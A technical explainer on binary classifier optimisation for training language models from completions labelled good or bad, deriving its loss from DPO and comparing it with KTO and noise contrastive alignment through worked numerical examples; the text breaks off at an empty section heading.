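# Binary classifier optimisation: training language models on completions labelled good or bad, and how sampling affects it

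## Good and bad completions as training data

Binary classifier optimisation (BCO) is a method for training a language model on completions, the texts it writes in response to prompts. Someone labels each completion individually as good or bad, for example by clicking a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Training then makes completions like the good ones more probable and completions like the bad ones less probable. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposed the method for the kind of feedback that users of services such as ChatGPT typically give.

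BCO is based on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of completions. Much of the difficulty with binary labels, including their sensitivity to how the completions were sampled, arises because one step in the derivation of DPO works for pairs but not for single completions.

### One prompt, two formats

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and the model could give either of these completions:

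- A: "Six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water so it stops cooking."
- B: "Boil the egg until it is done the way you like it."

A preference pair stores two completions in one record, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, while binary data stores each completion in its own record.

| Format | Prompt | Completion | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pair, one record | Soft-boiled egg, how long? | A and B | A chosen, B rejected |
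| Binary label, first record | Soft-boiled egg, how long? | A | good |
| Binary label, second record | Soft-boiled egg, how long? | B | bad |

Splitting n preference pairs gives 2n binary examples, with every chosen completion labelled good and every rejected one labelled bad. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) do this in their experiments and call the underlying assumption naive. An annotator who compares two excellent answers still has to reject one, so an excellent answer gets labelled bad. Turning binary labels into pairs is harder because it requires a good and a bad completion for the same prompt, and in a live product a prompt usually has only the completion the user saw.

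Products can collect binary labels more easily than preference pairs. To get a pair, a service has to generate a second answer, show both, and persuade the user to read and compare them. A thumbs-up takes one click on an answer the user was already reading. Jung and colleagues point to this simplicity and convenience, and Ethayarajh and colleagues describe binary data as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preferences. They give no prices, but the claim is hard to doubt.

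The standard public collections of feedback are still in preference format because, according to Ethayarajh and colleagues, the best methods so far needed pairs. Much of the evidence on binary training therefore comes from preference pairs that researchers have split into one good and one bad completion. Researchers can also convert ratings into binary labels by choosing a threshold and labelling everything above it good and everything below it bad. Jung and colleagues tested BCO on a paired preference dataset and on a set of five-point ratings based on real users' queries.

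### The reference model and the distance from it

A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible completion y of a prompt x. It predicts one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the probability of the whole completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products are tiny, so in practice people usually work with logarithms, where the log probability of a completion is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens.

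Developers usually train a model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token on a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this training on a smaller set of text closer to the intended use, often instructions with suitable responses. Preference training follows, on either pairs or binary labels. Before it begins, the developer saves a frozen copy of the model, normally the SFT model, as the reference model, π_ref. The model being trained, π_θ, starts out identical to π_ref and diverges from it as its weights are updated.

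The usual measure of how far it has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Draw completions from the model in training, take for each one the log of the ratio between its two probabilities, and average:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The result is zero when the two models agree on every completion and positive otherwise.

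The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at z = 0, about 0.88 at z = 2 and about 0.12 at z = −2.

### From a reward to the DPO loss

Imagine a reward r(x, y), a number for how much people like completion y as an answer to prompt x. A model that chases this number alone can end up writing ungrammatical text that happens to score well. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference model:

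$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The coefficient β (beta) sets how strongly training penalises the model for moving away from the reference model. With a large β the model stays close to the reference, and with a small one the reward dominates. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 0.1 worked well in most settings, both for DPO and for their own method.

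The older way to pursue this objective is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It first fits a separate reward model to preference pairs, and then trains the language model against that reward model on completions sampled along the way. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe RLHF as complex and often unstable. They found a way around it, because the objective has an exact solution:

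$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

π* is the best model because the objective for one prompt equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π*). Only the KL term depends on the model in training, and it reaches its minimum of zero when π_θ equals π*. So the optimal model is the reference model with each probability scaled up or down according to the reward, then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Z(x) can't be computed in practice because it is a sum over every text the model could write.

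Now take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

For any model π_θ, the quantity β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is its implicit reward for the completion, written r̂_θ(x, y) from here on. Computing it requires only two log-probabilities. The remaining term, β log Z(x), does not depend on y, so it is the same for every completion of a given prompt.

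The last ingredient is a model of how people choose, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone prefers completion y_w to completion y_l is the sigmoid of the difference in reward:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \,|\, x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Substitute the expression for the reward, and β log Z(x) turns up twice with opposite signs. It cancels. What is left depends only on implicit rewards, and DPO trains the model so that the choices people actually made come out as probable:

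$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Training uses no separate reward model and no sampling. The KL penalty has no separate term and instead enters implicitly through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes.

Suppose that in the egg example β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of completion A from −40 under the reference model to −30. The implicit reward of A is then 0.1 × 10 = 1. If the log-probability of completion B has fallen from −20 to −25, its implicit reward is −0.5. The difference between the two rewards is 1.5, the sigmoid of that difference is about 0.82, and the loss on this pair is about 0.20. At the start of training, both implicit rewards were zero and the loss was about 0.69.

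B is still the more probable completion, by a factor of e⁵, or nearly 150. The implicit reward measures how far a completion's probability has changed from the reference model's, not how likely the model is to write it.

### What happens without a partner

A user who clicks thumbs-up has not compared anything. The click answers a different question, whether this completion is good at all. The obvious counterpart to Bradley–Terry would make the probability of a good label the sigmoid of the reward itself:

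$$p(\text{good}\,|\,x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y)\big) = \sigma\big(\hat r_{\theta}(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)\big)$$

where the second equality holds for the optimal model. Here β log Z(x) stays, because there is no second completion to subtract.

The leftover term is a kind of average of the reward over the reference model's own completions, weighted towards the best of them. It is high on prompts that the reference model already handles well and low on prompts where it mostly fails. The optimal model's implicit reward is the true reward minus this baseline, so it measures how good a completion is *for that prompt*.

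The implicit reward can conflict with thumbs-up labels, even for the optimal model. Suppose users click thumbs-up whenever the true reward is above zero, and β log Z(x) is 2 on an easy prompt and −2 on a hard one. A completion with a reward of 1 on the easy prompt earns a thumbs-up, but its implicit reward is −1, since the reference model could already do better. A completion with a reward of −1 on the hard prompt earns a thumbs-down, but its implicit reward is +1. The completion users liked ranks below the one they disliked, so no single cut-off on the implicit reward classifies both correctly.

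Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a more general version. Adding any amount h(x) to the reward of every completion of a prompt x leaves the optimal model and all the Bradley–Terry preferences unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues had already established. But it changes the value of a single completion, meaning the sigmoid of its reward measured from a fixed reference point. Preference pairs therefore can't determine the absolute level of the reward on a prompt, whereas a binary label depends on that level.

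The theorem assumes a fixed reference point. If it instead changed with the prompt by the same h(x), it would cancel the shift entirely. Binary methods are based on roughly this idea. BCO and the related method KTO both subtract a reference point from the implicit reward before classifying a completion as good or bad, though they compute it differently. A single reference point for all prompts can correct for the typical size of β log Z(x) but not for its variation between prompts, so it matters which prompts the good and bad labels come from.

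### Dates, and a common yardstick

Ethayarajh and colleagues count unlikelihood training, from 2019, among the first methods to align language models using binary signals. Another early approach, conditional SFT, puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each training text, then puts the "good" marker in the prompt when the model is in use. Neither approach uses an implicit reward.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) went online on 29 May 2023 and appeared at the NeurIPS conference. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) followed in February 2024, with a loss based on a psychological theory of how people value gains and losses. BCO, first released as a preprint in April 2024, instead starts from a proof that the loss of an ordinary two-class classifier on implicit rewards is an upper bound on the DPO loss. A revised version of the BCO paper appeared at the ACL conference in Vienna in July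 2025.

Researchers mostly compare such methods by win rate. Two systems answer the same prompts, a judge picks the better answer to each, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which the system under test is picked. The judge is usually another language model, because human judges are slower and more expensive.

To check how far GPT-4 can be trusted as a judge, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared it with hired annotators on conversations from OpenAssistant, a public dataset. They sampled 256 prompts and left out those that needed specialist knowledge, which gave 214 comparisons for each of two trained models. The annotators chose between the model's answer and the answer already in the dataset. They gave the KTO model a win rate of 72.9% and the DPO model 62.1%, while GPT-4 gave them 65.2% and 60.0%. Both judges ranked the KTO model higher, but only the annotators' gap was statistically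 significant.

GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 68.7% of individual comparisons for KTO and 65.9% for DPO. Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, since two judges voting independently at those win rates would agree on roughly 57% and 52% of comparisons. A gap of a few points in a model-judged win rate is therefore weak evidence that one training method beats another.

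## Training a classifier whose score is the model's own reward

A two-class classifier, such as a spam filter, computes a score for each input, called the logit, and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function σ. Jung and colleagues use the implicit reward r̂_θ(x, y) as the logit, so the language model being trained is also the classifier. The probability that completion y is good is then σ(r̂_θ(x, y)), which can be computed without training a second network.

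This probability is 0.5 when the implicit reward is zero, so the classifier labels a completion good if the trained model is more likely to write it than the reference model is, and bad if it is less likely. Correcting a mistake requires changing the trained model's probability of writing the completion, so training the classifier also trains the model.

### The loss and its gradient

Good completions have the target 1 and bad ones the target 0. Binary cross-entropy (BCE), the standard loss for two classes, is minus the log of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Since 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z), this comes to

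$$L_{\text{BCE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D^+}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y))\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D^-}\big[\log\sigma(-\hat r_\theta(x,y))\big]$$

where D⁺ holds the good completions and D⁻ the bad ones. In the egg example, completion A had an implicit reward of 1 and completion B one of −0.5. Their losses are 0.31 and 0.47, which add up to 0.79. Before training, each loss was 0.69 and the total was 1.39.

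The gradient for a single example depends on its label:

$$\text{good:}\;\; -\beta\,\sigma(-\hat r_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x) \qquad\quad \text{bad:}\;\; +\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$$

Gradient descent raises the log-probability of a good completion and lowers that of a bad one. The sigmoid factor in the gradient is the probability that the classifier currently assigns to the wrong label. For a good completion, it is 0.5 at the start, 0.88 if the reward has fallen to −2, and 0.12 if the reward has risen to 2. Examples therefore have less influence as the classifier assigns more probability to their correct labels.

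DPO's gradient contains the same two log-probability terms, but both have the same weight, σ(r̂_θ(x, y_l) − r̂_θ(x, y_w)). For the egg pair that weight is 0.18, whereas BCE gives A a weight of 0.27 and B a weight of 0.38. BCE can be used on single labels because a completion's weight depends only on its own reward, while in DPO it also depends on the reward of the other completion in the pair.

A completion's implicit reward can never exceed −β log π_ref(y|x), because no probability can exceed one. With β at 0.1, completion A, which had a log-probability of −40 under the reference model, can reach a reward of 4 at most. If the reference model already gave a one-word answer a probability of 0.37, that answer's reward can't go above 0.1, so if it is labelled good, its loss stays above 0.64 however long training lasts. Completions labelled bad have no corresponding limit, because a log-probability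 can fall indefinitely.

### Why BCE is an upper bound on the DPO loss

Jung and colleagues justify the loss by proving that it always exceeds the DPO loss on the same pairs. Take one preference pair and write a for the implicit reward of the good completion and b for *minus* that of the bad one. The difference between the two rewards is then a + b, and the DPO loss on the pair is

$$-\log\sigma(a+b) = \log\big(1+e^{-(a+b)}\big)$$

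The BCE loss on the same two completions is

$$-\log\sigma(a)-\log\sigma(b) = \log\big[(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b})\big] = \log\big(1+e^{-(a+b)}+e^{-a}+e^{-b}\big)$$

The last expression has two extra terms inside the logarithm, both positive, so BCE is always larger. (The first preprint of the BCO paper has a misplaced bracket here that puts those two terms outside the logarithm. The 2025 version has the line right.) Averaging over pairs preserves the inequality. Subtracting one expression from the other gives the exact gap:

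$$\text{gap} = \log\!\left(1+\frac{e^{-a}+e^{-b}}{1+e^{-(a+b)}}\right)$$

Suppose the good completion has a reward of −1 and the bad one −3, so that a = −1 and b = 3. Both completions are then less probable than under the reference model. The DPO loss is log(1 + e⁻²) = 0.127. The BCE loss is log(1 + e) + log(1 + e⁻³) = 1.313 + 0.049 = 1.362, more than ten times as much. The DPO loss is small because it depends only on the difference between the two rewards, and the bad completion's has fallen further. Almost all of the BCE loss comes from the good completion's drop in probability.

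The gap is easier to interpret in a second form. Let m be the midpoint of the two rewards and d their difference. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by e^((a+b)/2) turns the gap into log(1 + cosh(m)/cosh(d/2)), where cosh is a U-shaped function with its minimum at zero. For a given difference, the gap is smallest when the two rewards are equally far from zero on opposite sides, and it grows as m moves away from zero in either direction.

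| Reward, good | Reward, bad | DPO loss | BCE loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0.693 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.201 | 0.787 | 0.586 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.127 | 0.627 | 0.500 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.127 | 1.362 | 1.235 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.127 | 1.362 | 1.235 |

DPO assigns the same loss to the last three rows. BCE assigns the lowest loss to the one where zero falls between the rewards. BCO adds a moving reference point to BCE to keep the midpoint between the rewards near the dividing line.

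### How much the bound explains

Jung and colleagues start their proof from pairs and extend it to single completions by splitting an average. The average of a sum over the pairs equals the sum of two averages, one involving only the good completions and the other only the bad ones, so the result doesn't depend on how the completions are paired. The data doesn't have to contain pairs, as long as the good and bad completions look like the two halves of some set of pairs. In particular, both halves must have the same distribution of prompts, which thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from a live product often won't. If the prompt distributions differ, BCE can still be computed, but the theorem no longer connects it to DPO.

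Even if the prompts match, lowering the BCE loss need not lower the DPO loss that it bounds from above. Jung and colleagues list this among their limitations and add that the gap could affect how well the model generalises. For example, if training moves the pair with rewards of −1 and −3 to 0 and −0.5, the BCE loss falls from 1.362 to 1.167 while the DPO loss rises from 0.127 to 0.474. This is plausible because at −1 and −3 the good completion has a weight of 0.73 and the bad one a weight of 0.05, so training goes almost entirely into raising the good one's reward. If the two completions share much of their wording, the bad one's reward will tend to rise too.

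The theorem also holds for too many losses to help pick a good one. Subtracting the same constant from both rewards leaves their difference unchanged, so the inequality still holds, as the 2025 version proves. With a constant of 100, every good completion gets a weight of nearly 1 and every bad one a weight of nearly 0. Training then amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the good completions, which also minimises an upper bound on the DPO loss. Plain BCE satisfies the theorem as BCO does, but it performed worse than DPO in Jung and colleagues' experiments.

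A low average BCE loss limits the share of pairs that the model puts in the wrong order. If the bad completion's reward is at least as high as the good one's, the pair's loss is lowest when both rewards are zero. That minimum is 1.386, which is also the loss at the start of training. The share of wrongly ordered pairs therefore can't exceed the average loss divided by 1.386. An average of 0.6 allows up to 43%, and an average of 0.1 allows about 7%. This bound explains how labels on single completions can teach a model to rank completions it has never seen compared. It doesn't predict how the result will compare with DPO, and it is of little use if the loss can't get low.

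### Where the loss reaches its minimum

How low BCE can go depends on how much the good and bad completions overlap. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, derive the minimum without going through DPO at all:

$$\min L = \log 4 - 2\,\mathrm{JS}(D^+\,\|\,D^-)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. It is the average of the KL divergences of each distribution from an equal mixture of the two. When the distributions are identical, JS is zero and the loss can't fall below its starting value of log 4, or 1.386. When they never overlap, JS is log 2 and the loss can fall to zero. Haldar and colleagues state the result for BCO, but the minimum is the same when the reference point is fixed at zero.

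The classifier reaches this minimum when the implicit reward of each completion equals the log of the ratio between its frequency among the good examples and its frequency among the bad ones. With β at 0.1, this requires large changes in the model's probabilities. A completion that is twice as common among the good examples needs a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, so the model must write it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as often as before.

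The BCE loss has a different optimum from DPO's. If 100 people compare the two egg answers and 88 choose A, splitting the comparisons into single labels makes A good 88 times and bad 12 times, and B the reverse. The BCE loss is lowest when A has a reward of log(88/12), or about 2, and B has a reward of about −2. BCE therefore ranks the answers correctly, but its reward difference of 4 is twice DPO's optimum of 2, where σ(2) is 0.88. The average DPO loss is 0.50 at the BCE optimum, compared with 0.37 at DPO's own optimum and 0.69 before training. The discrepancy comes from the loss itself, since the prompts match perfectly and it would remain even with unlimited data.

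Haldar and colleagues' equation assumes the implicit reward can take any value. But a language model's probabilities must sum to one, and the reward for a completion that was already likely can't rise much. A real model may therefore not reach the minimum, so the equation is safest to use as a lower limit on the loss.

### Classifiers that only score

Researchers can also train a separate classifier on completions labelled good or bad and use its logit as a reward model. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) did this with preference pairs in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, treating the two members of each pair as independent examples. They argue that a reward model only has to rank completions correctly, because a system that picks the best of several candidates uses only their order. The classifier orders a pair correctly whenever it classifies both members correctly,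 so its chance of misordering the pair is at most the sum of its error rates on the two members.

The experiments tested small neural networks and decision trees whose input was an embedding, a list of numbers representing the prompt and completion. The completions came from six language models: three open-source models and a fine-tuned version of each. Larger open-source reward models stood in for human annotators. For each test prompt, the trained classifier chose among 500 candidate answers. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry reward models trained on the same pairs, and their performance fell less when the annotations were noisy, but Bradley–Terry was ahead when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

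This suggests that, for binary labels in general, discarding the pairing can do little harm and may even help when annotators make many mistakes. The result applies only partly to BCO, because Sun and colleagues' classifier can give any completion any score without affecting what the language model writes, whereas BCO's score is a change in the model's probabilities. The size of the scores therefore matters as well as their order, and when training lowers the probability of a bad completion, the lost probability goes to other completions, many of which nobody has labelled.

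### Noise Contrastive Alignment

A more closely related method uses the same implicit reward and sigmoid for a different classification task. In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) imagine drawing a completion from either the reference model or the optimal model π*, with equal chances, and guessing which model it came from. The correct logit is log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y)/α − log Z(x), where α plays the role of β in the original objective and Z(x) is again the sum that nobody can compute exactly.

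Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA) estimates Z(x) from K completions of the same prompt, each with a numerical rating r_i. The loss for one prompt is

$$L_{\text{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[w_i\log\sigma(\hat r_i) + \tfrac{1}{K}\log\sigma(-\hat r_i)\Big], \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

where r̂_i is the implicit reward of completion i. Every completion, good or bad, has one term that raises it and one that lowers it. At the start of training the two sigmoids are equal, so a completion rises if its weight w_i is above 1/K and falls if it is below. Take four completions with ratings of 8, 6, 5 and 3 out of 10, and let α be 1. Their weights are 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.01, and only the first is above 0.25. The completion rated 6 falls, although a user who saw it alone might well have given it a thumbs-up and BCE would then have raised it.

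For a preference pair, with α close to zero, the loss reduces to

$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat r_l)$$

BCE on the same pair would be −log σ(r̂_w) − log σ(−r̂_l). The other loss has an extra term that limits the chosen completion's reward. Setting the derivative to zero shows that this reward settles at log 2, whereas BCE keeps raising a good completion's reward, with a shrinking gradient, until it reaches its maximum.

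NCA and BCE both constrain the absolute level of each reward, which DPO does not. Chen and colleagues argue that this is why the chosen completion often becomes less probable during DPO training, which is a known problem. When they trained on pairs of solutions to reasoning problems, the chosen completions became less probable under DPO and more probable under NCA. Mixtral-8×7B's average score on eight reasoning, coding and maths benchmarks was 56.3 before preference training, 50.1 after DPO and 57.9 after NCA. They suggest that the falling probability caused DPO's poor results, since the chosen completion in reasoning tasks is often the correct answer. This is plausible, but the two losses also differ in other ways, and the experiment didn't isolate the effect of constraining the reward.

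However, NCA can't replace BCO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. If a prompt has only one completion, K is 1 and the weight w_1 is 1, whatever the rating. The loss becomes −log σ(r̂) − log σ(−r̂), which is lowest at a reward of zero, so neither a thumbs-up nor a thumbs-down would move the model from its starting point.

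## Where the line between good and bad is drawn

With its dividing line at zero, plain BCE heavily penalises a good completion that has become less probable, even if the bad completion of the same prompt has fallen much further. BCO moves the line by subtracting a reference point, δ (delta), from every reward before applying the sigmoid:

$$L_{\text{BCO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D^+}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-\delta)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D^-}\big[\log\sigma(-(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-\delta))\big]$$

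A completion now counts as good if its reward is above δ. Jung and colleagues call this the reward shift. The loss remains an upper bound on the DPO loss for any constant δ, so they choose the value that brings the two losses closest together.

### The midpoint of a pair

For one pair, the size of the gap depends on the two extra terms inside the logarithm of the BCE loss. With the shift, they add up to

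$$e^{-(\hat r_w-\delta)} + e^{\,\hat r_l-\delta}$$

where r̂_w and r̂_l are the rewards of the good and the bad completion. Jung and colleagues call this sum the error term and prove that it is smallest when δ is the midpoint of the two rewards, which puts the shifted rewards equally far from zero on opposite sides.

For the pair with rewards of −1 (good) and −3 (bad), the midpoint is −2, and subtracting it turns the rewards into 1 and −1. The BCE loss falls from 1.362 to 0.627, while the DPO loss stays at 0.127. The weights in the gradient change from 0.73 for the good completion and 0.05 for the bad one to 0.27 for both, so training raises the good completion and lowers the bad one with equal weight.

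Binary data doesn't record which two completions belong together, so BCO can't draw the line at the midpoint of each pair's rewards. If it could, the loss on a pair would be −2 log σ((r̂_w − r̂_l)/2). This is twice the DPO loss with β halved, so BCO would be DPO with a weaker tie to the reference model.

### One line for the whole dataset

BCO uses the midpoint of two averages instead:

$$\delta = \tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D^+}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D^-}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big]\Big)$$

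The rewards change throughout training, and a single batch gives only a noisy estimate of their averages. Jung and colleagues therefore make training more stable by tracking δ with an exponential moving average, a running value that each new batch shifts a little.

The proof that BCO's midpoint is optimal covers only a single pair of one good and one bad completion. Over a whole dataset, the average loss is lowest at the threshold δ where good and bad completions have the same average probability of being given the wrong label. An ordinary classifier would learn this value as its intercept. It equals BCO's midpoint if the good and bad rewards are spread symmetrically and equally widely around their averages. Otherwise, the midpoint is an approximation.

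The formula gives the two classes equal influence regardless of how many examples each has. Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer* documentation, for the open-source training library TRL, instead describes δ as the moving average of all implicit rewards. The two definitions agree when good and bad labels are equally common. Otherwise, the overall average moves towards the average reward of the more common class, which is why Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, keep a separate moving average for each class.

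Using a single δ for every prompt has a drawback even when the labels are balanced. Suppose a dataset has two prompts, each with one good and one bad completion. The rewards are 0 and −2 for prompt A, and −4 and −6 for prompt B. The good completions average −2 and the bad ones −4, so δ is −3.

| Completion | Reward | Loss, δ = 0 | Loss, δ = −3 | Loss, own midpoint for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
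| A, good | 0 | 0.693 | 0.049 | 0.313 |
| A, bad | −2 | 0.127 | 1.313 | 0.313 |
| B, good | −4 | 4.018 | 1.313 | 0.313 |
| B, bad | −6 | 0.002 | 0.049 | 0.313 |
| Total | | 4.84 | 2.72 | 1.25 |

The model ranks both pairs correctly and by the same margin, and the DPO loss is 0.127 on each. But with δ at −3, A's bad completion is above the line and B's good one is below it, so these two completions each have a loss of 1.313. No other shared value of δ gives a lower total loss. Setting δ to −3 is still clearly better than setting it to zero, where B's good completion alone has a loss of about 4.

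A's bad completion and B's good one each have a weight of 0.73 in the gradient, and the other two each have a weight of 0.05. Training therefore mostly lowers the reward of A's bad completion and raises that of B's good one. Both changes widen the margins, so they don't directly harm the ranking, but much of the training serves to bring the two prompts' rewards to a common level, which DPO never requires.

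The prompt-only term β log Z(x) can produce these rewards. Suppose the good completion has a true reward of 1 and the bad one −1 on both prompts. If β log Z(x) is 1 for A and 5 for B, the optimal model's implicit rewards are the ones in the table. A value of 5 for B means the reference model can already write much better answers than either labelled one, so the optimal model should write both less often. BCO would nevertheless raise the probability of B's good completion again.

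Length can have a similar effect, because a completion's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If β is 0.1 and the log-probability of each token falls by 0.1 on average, the reward falls by 0.5 for a 50-token answer and by 5 for a 500-token answer. A dataset that mixes one-line questions with requests for essays is therefore likely to have rewards at very different levels.

### KTO's value function

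KTO uses the same labels and implicit reward as BCO, but a different loss curve and reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues derived it from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain gains and losses. According to the theory, people judge an outcome by its distance from a reference point. Each additional dollar matters less the further they are from that point, and losses matter more than gains of the same size. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 experiments, the median person valued a gain of z dollars at z^0.88 and a loss of z dollars at −2.25 × z^0.88, so a gain of $100 is worth about 58 and a loss of $100 about −129.

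The exponent made training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with the sigmoid, which also flattens out on both sides of the reference point. The value of a completion in KTO is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-z_{\text{ref}}\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(z_{\text{ref}}-\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad}\end{cases}$$

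and the loss is

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

The weights λ_D and λ_U, for "desirable" and "undesirable" completions, replace Kahneman and Tversky's 2.25. Both are 1 by default, and a developer who cares more about avoiding bad answers than about producing good ones can raise λ_U. In the loss, λ_y is whichever weight applies to the example, and it only keeps the loss from becoming negative. Unlike in prospect theory, the weights depend on the label, not on which side of the reference point the reward falls. A good completion with a reward below z_ref therefore has the weight λ_D, even though Kahneman and Tversky would count it as a loss.

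With both weights at 1, the KTO loss on an example is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong label, and the BCO loss is minus the log of the probability it assigns to the right label. The two losses are close when the classifier is nearly right. For example, a good completion 3 above the reference point has a KTO loss of 0.047 and a BCO loss of 0.049. But a good completion 10 below the reference point, which the classifier gets badly wrong, has a KTO loss of just under 1 and a BCO loss of 10.

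### How KTO estimates its reference point

Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge a completion against everything else the model might have written. In principle, z_ref is therefore β times the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model, which is the average implicit reward of the trained model's own completions. They reason that if a crude change raises the rewards of all completions, good and bad, z_ref rises too and the loss doesn't improve, so the model has to learn what distinguishes good completions from the rest.

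Sampling new completions at every step would be too slow, so they reuse the ones in the microbatch, the small group of examples that the computer processes together. They combine the first prompt with the second completion, the second prompt with the third completion, and so on, with the last prompt getting the first completion. For m examples, the estimate is

$$z_{\text{ref}} = \max\left(0,\;\frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}|x_i)}\right),\qquad y_{m+1}=y_1$$

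(Jung and colleagues leave out the β when they restate this formula, which would put z_ref on a different scale from the rewards.)

The question about the soft-boiled egg might be paired with instructions for resetting a router. Suppose four such pairs have log-ratios of 3, 1, −2 and 2. Their average is 1, so with β at 0.1, z_ref is 0.1. If the log-ratios are instead −6, 2, −3 and −1, their average is −2 and z_ref is zero.

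The mismatches require an extra pass through the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept this because annotators have often picked out the matching completions as clearly good or clearly bad, which gives them unusually large positive or negative rewards. They clip the estimate at zero because a KL divergence can't be negative. Clipping makes the estimate less variable but biases it upwards. They acknowledge the bias but argue that people don't see the full range of a model's answers either, and are likely to judge by the ones they rated recently. All examples in a microbatch share the same z_ref, and training treats it as a constant, so it can't reduce the loss by changing the reference point directly.

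### What each reference point stands for

For the optimal model, it is possible to work out what the two reference points would do if they could be computed exactly for each prompt. The optimal model's implicit reward is r(x, y) − β log Z(x). Averaging it over the model's own completions gives KTO's ideal reference point, the average true reward of those completions minus the same β log Z(x). Subtracting one from the other leaves

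$$r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*}\big[r(x,y')\big]$$

The prompt-only term cancels. KTO would class a completion as good if it was better than the optimal model's completions for that prompt are on average.

The same calculation works for BCO if the labelled completions resemble the reference model's own. It gives r(x, y) minus the average true reward of the *reference* model's completions, so BCO would class a completion as good if it was better than the reference model's average answer. Neither result holds in practice, because KTO averages over a microbatch and BCO over the whole dataset, which leaves most of the differences between prompts in place.

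The two averages also have opposite signs. The trained model's own completions have an average reward of zero or more, since this is β times KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref). The reference model's completions have an average reward of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

which is zero or less. The further the trained model moves, the lower this average gets. With β at 0.1, an average reward of −2 corresponds to a divergence of 20.

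Jung and colleagues base their main objection to KTO on this equation. KTO's loss pushes the rewards of good completions above z_ref and those of bad ones below it, which keeps the average reward of the training data near z_ref. Clipping keeps z_ref from going below zero. But if the training data resembles the reference model's completions, the average reward must fall below zero for the model to learn much. They argue that KTO's clipping therefore holds the model too close to its starting point.

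The argument is sound about the direction of the effect, but its assumption about the data is rough. Jung and colleagues first fine-tune the model on the chosen completions and use the result as the reference model. The chosen completions may therefore be typical of the reference model's output, but the rejected ones need not be.

### How strongly each example counts

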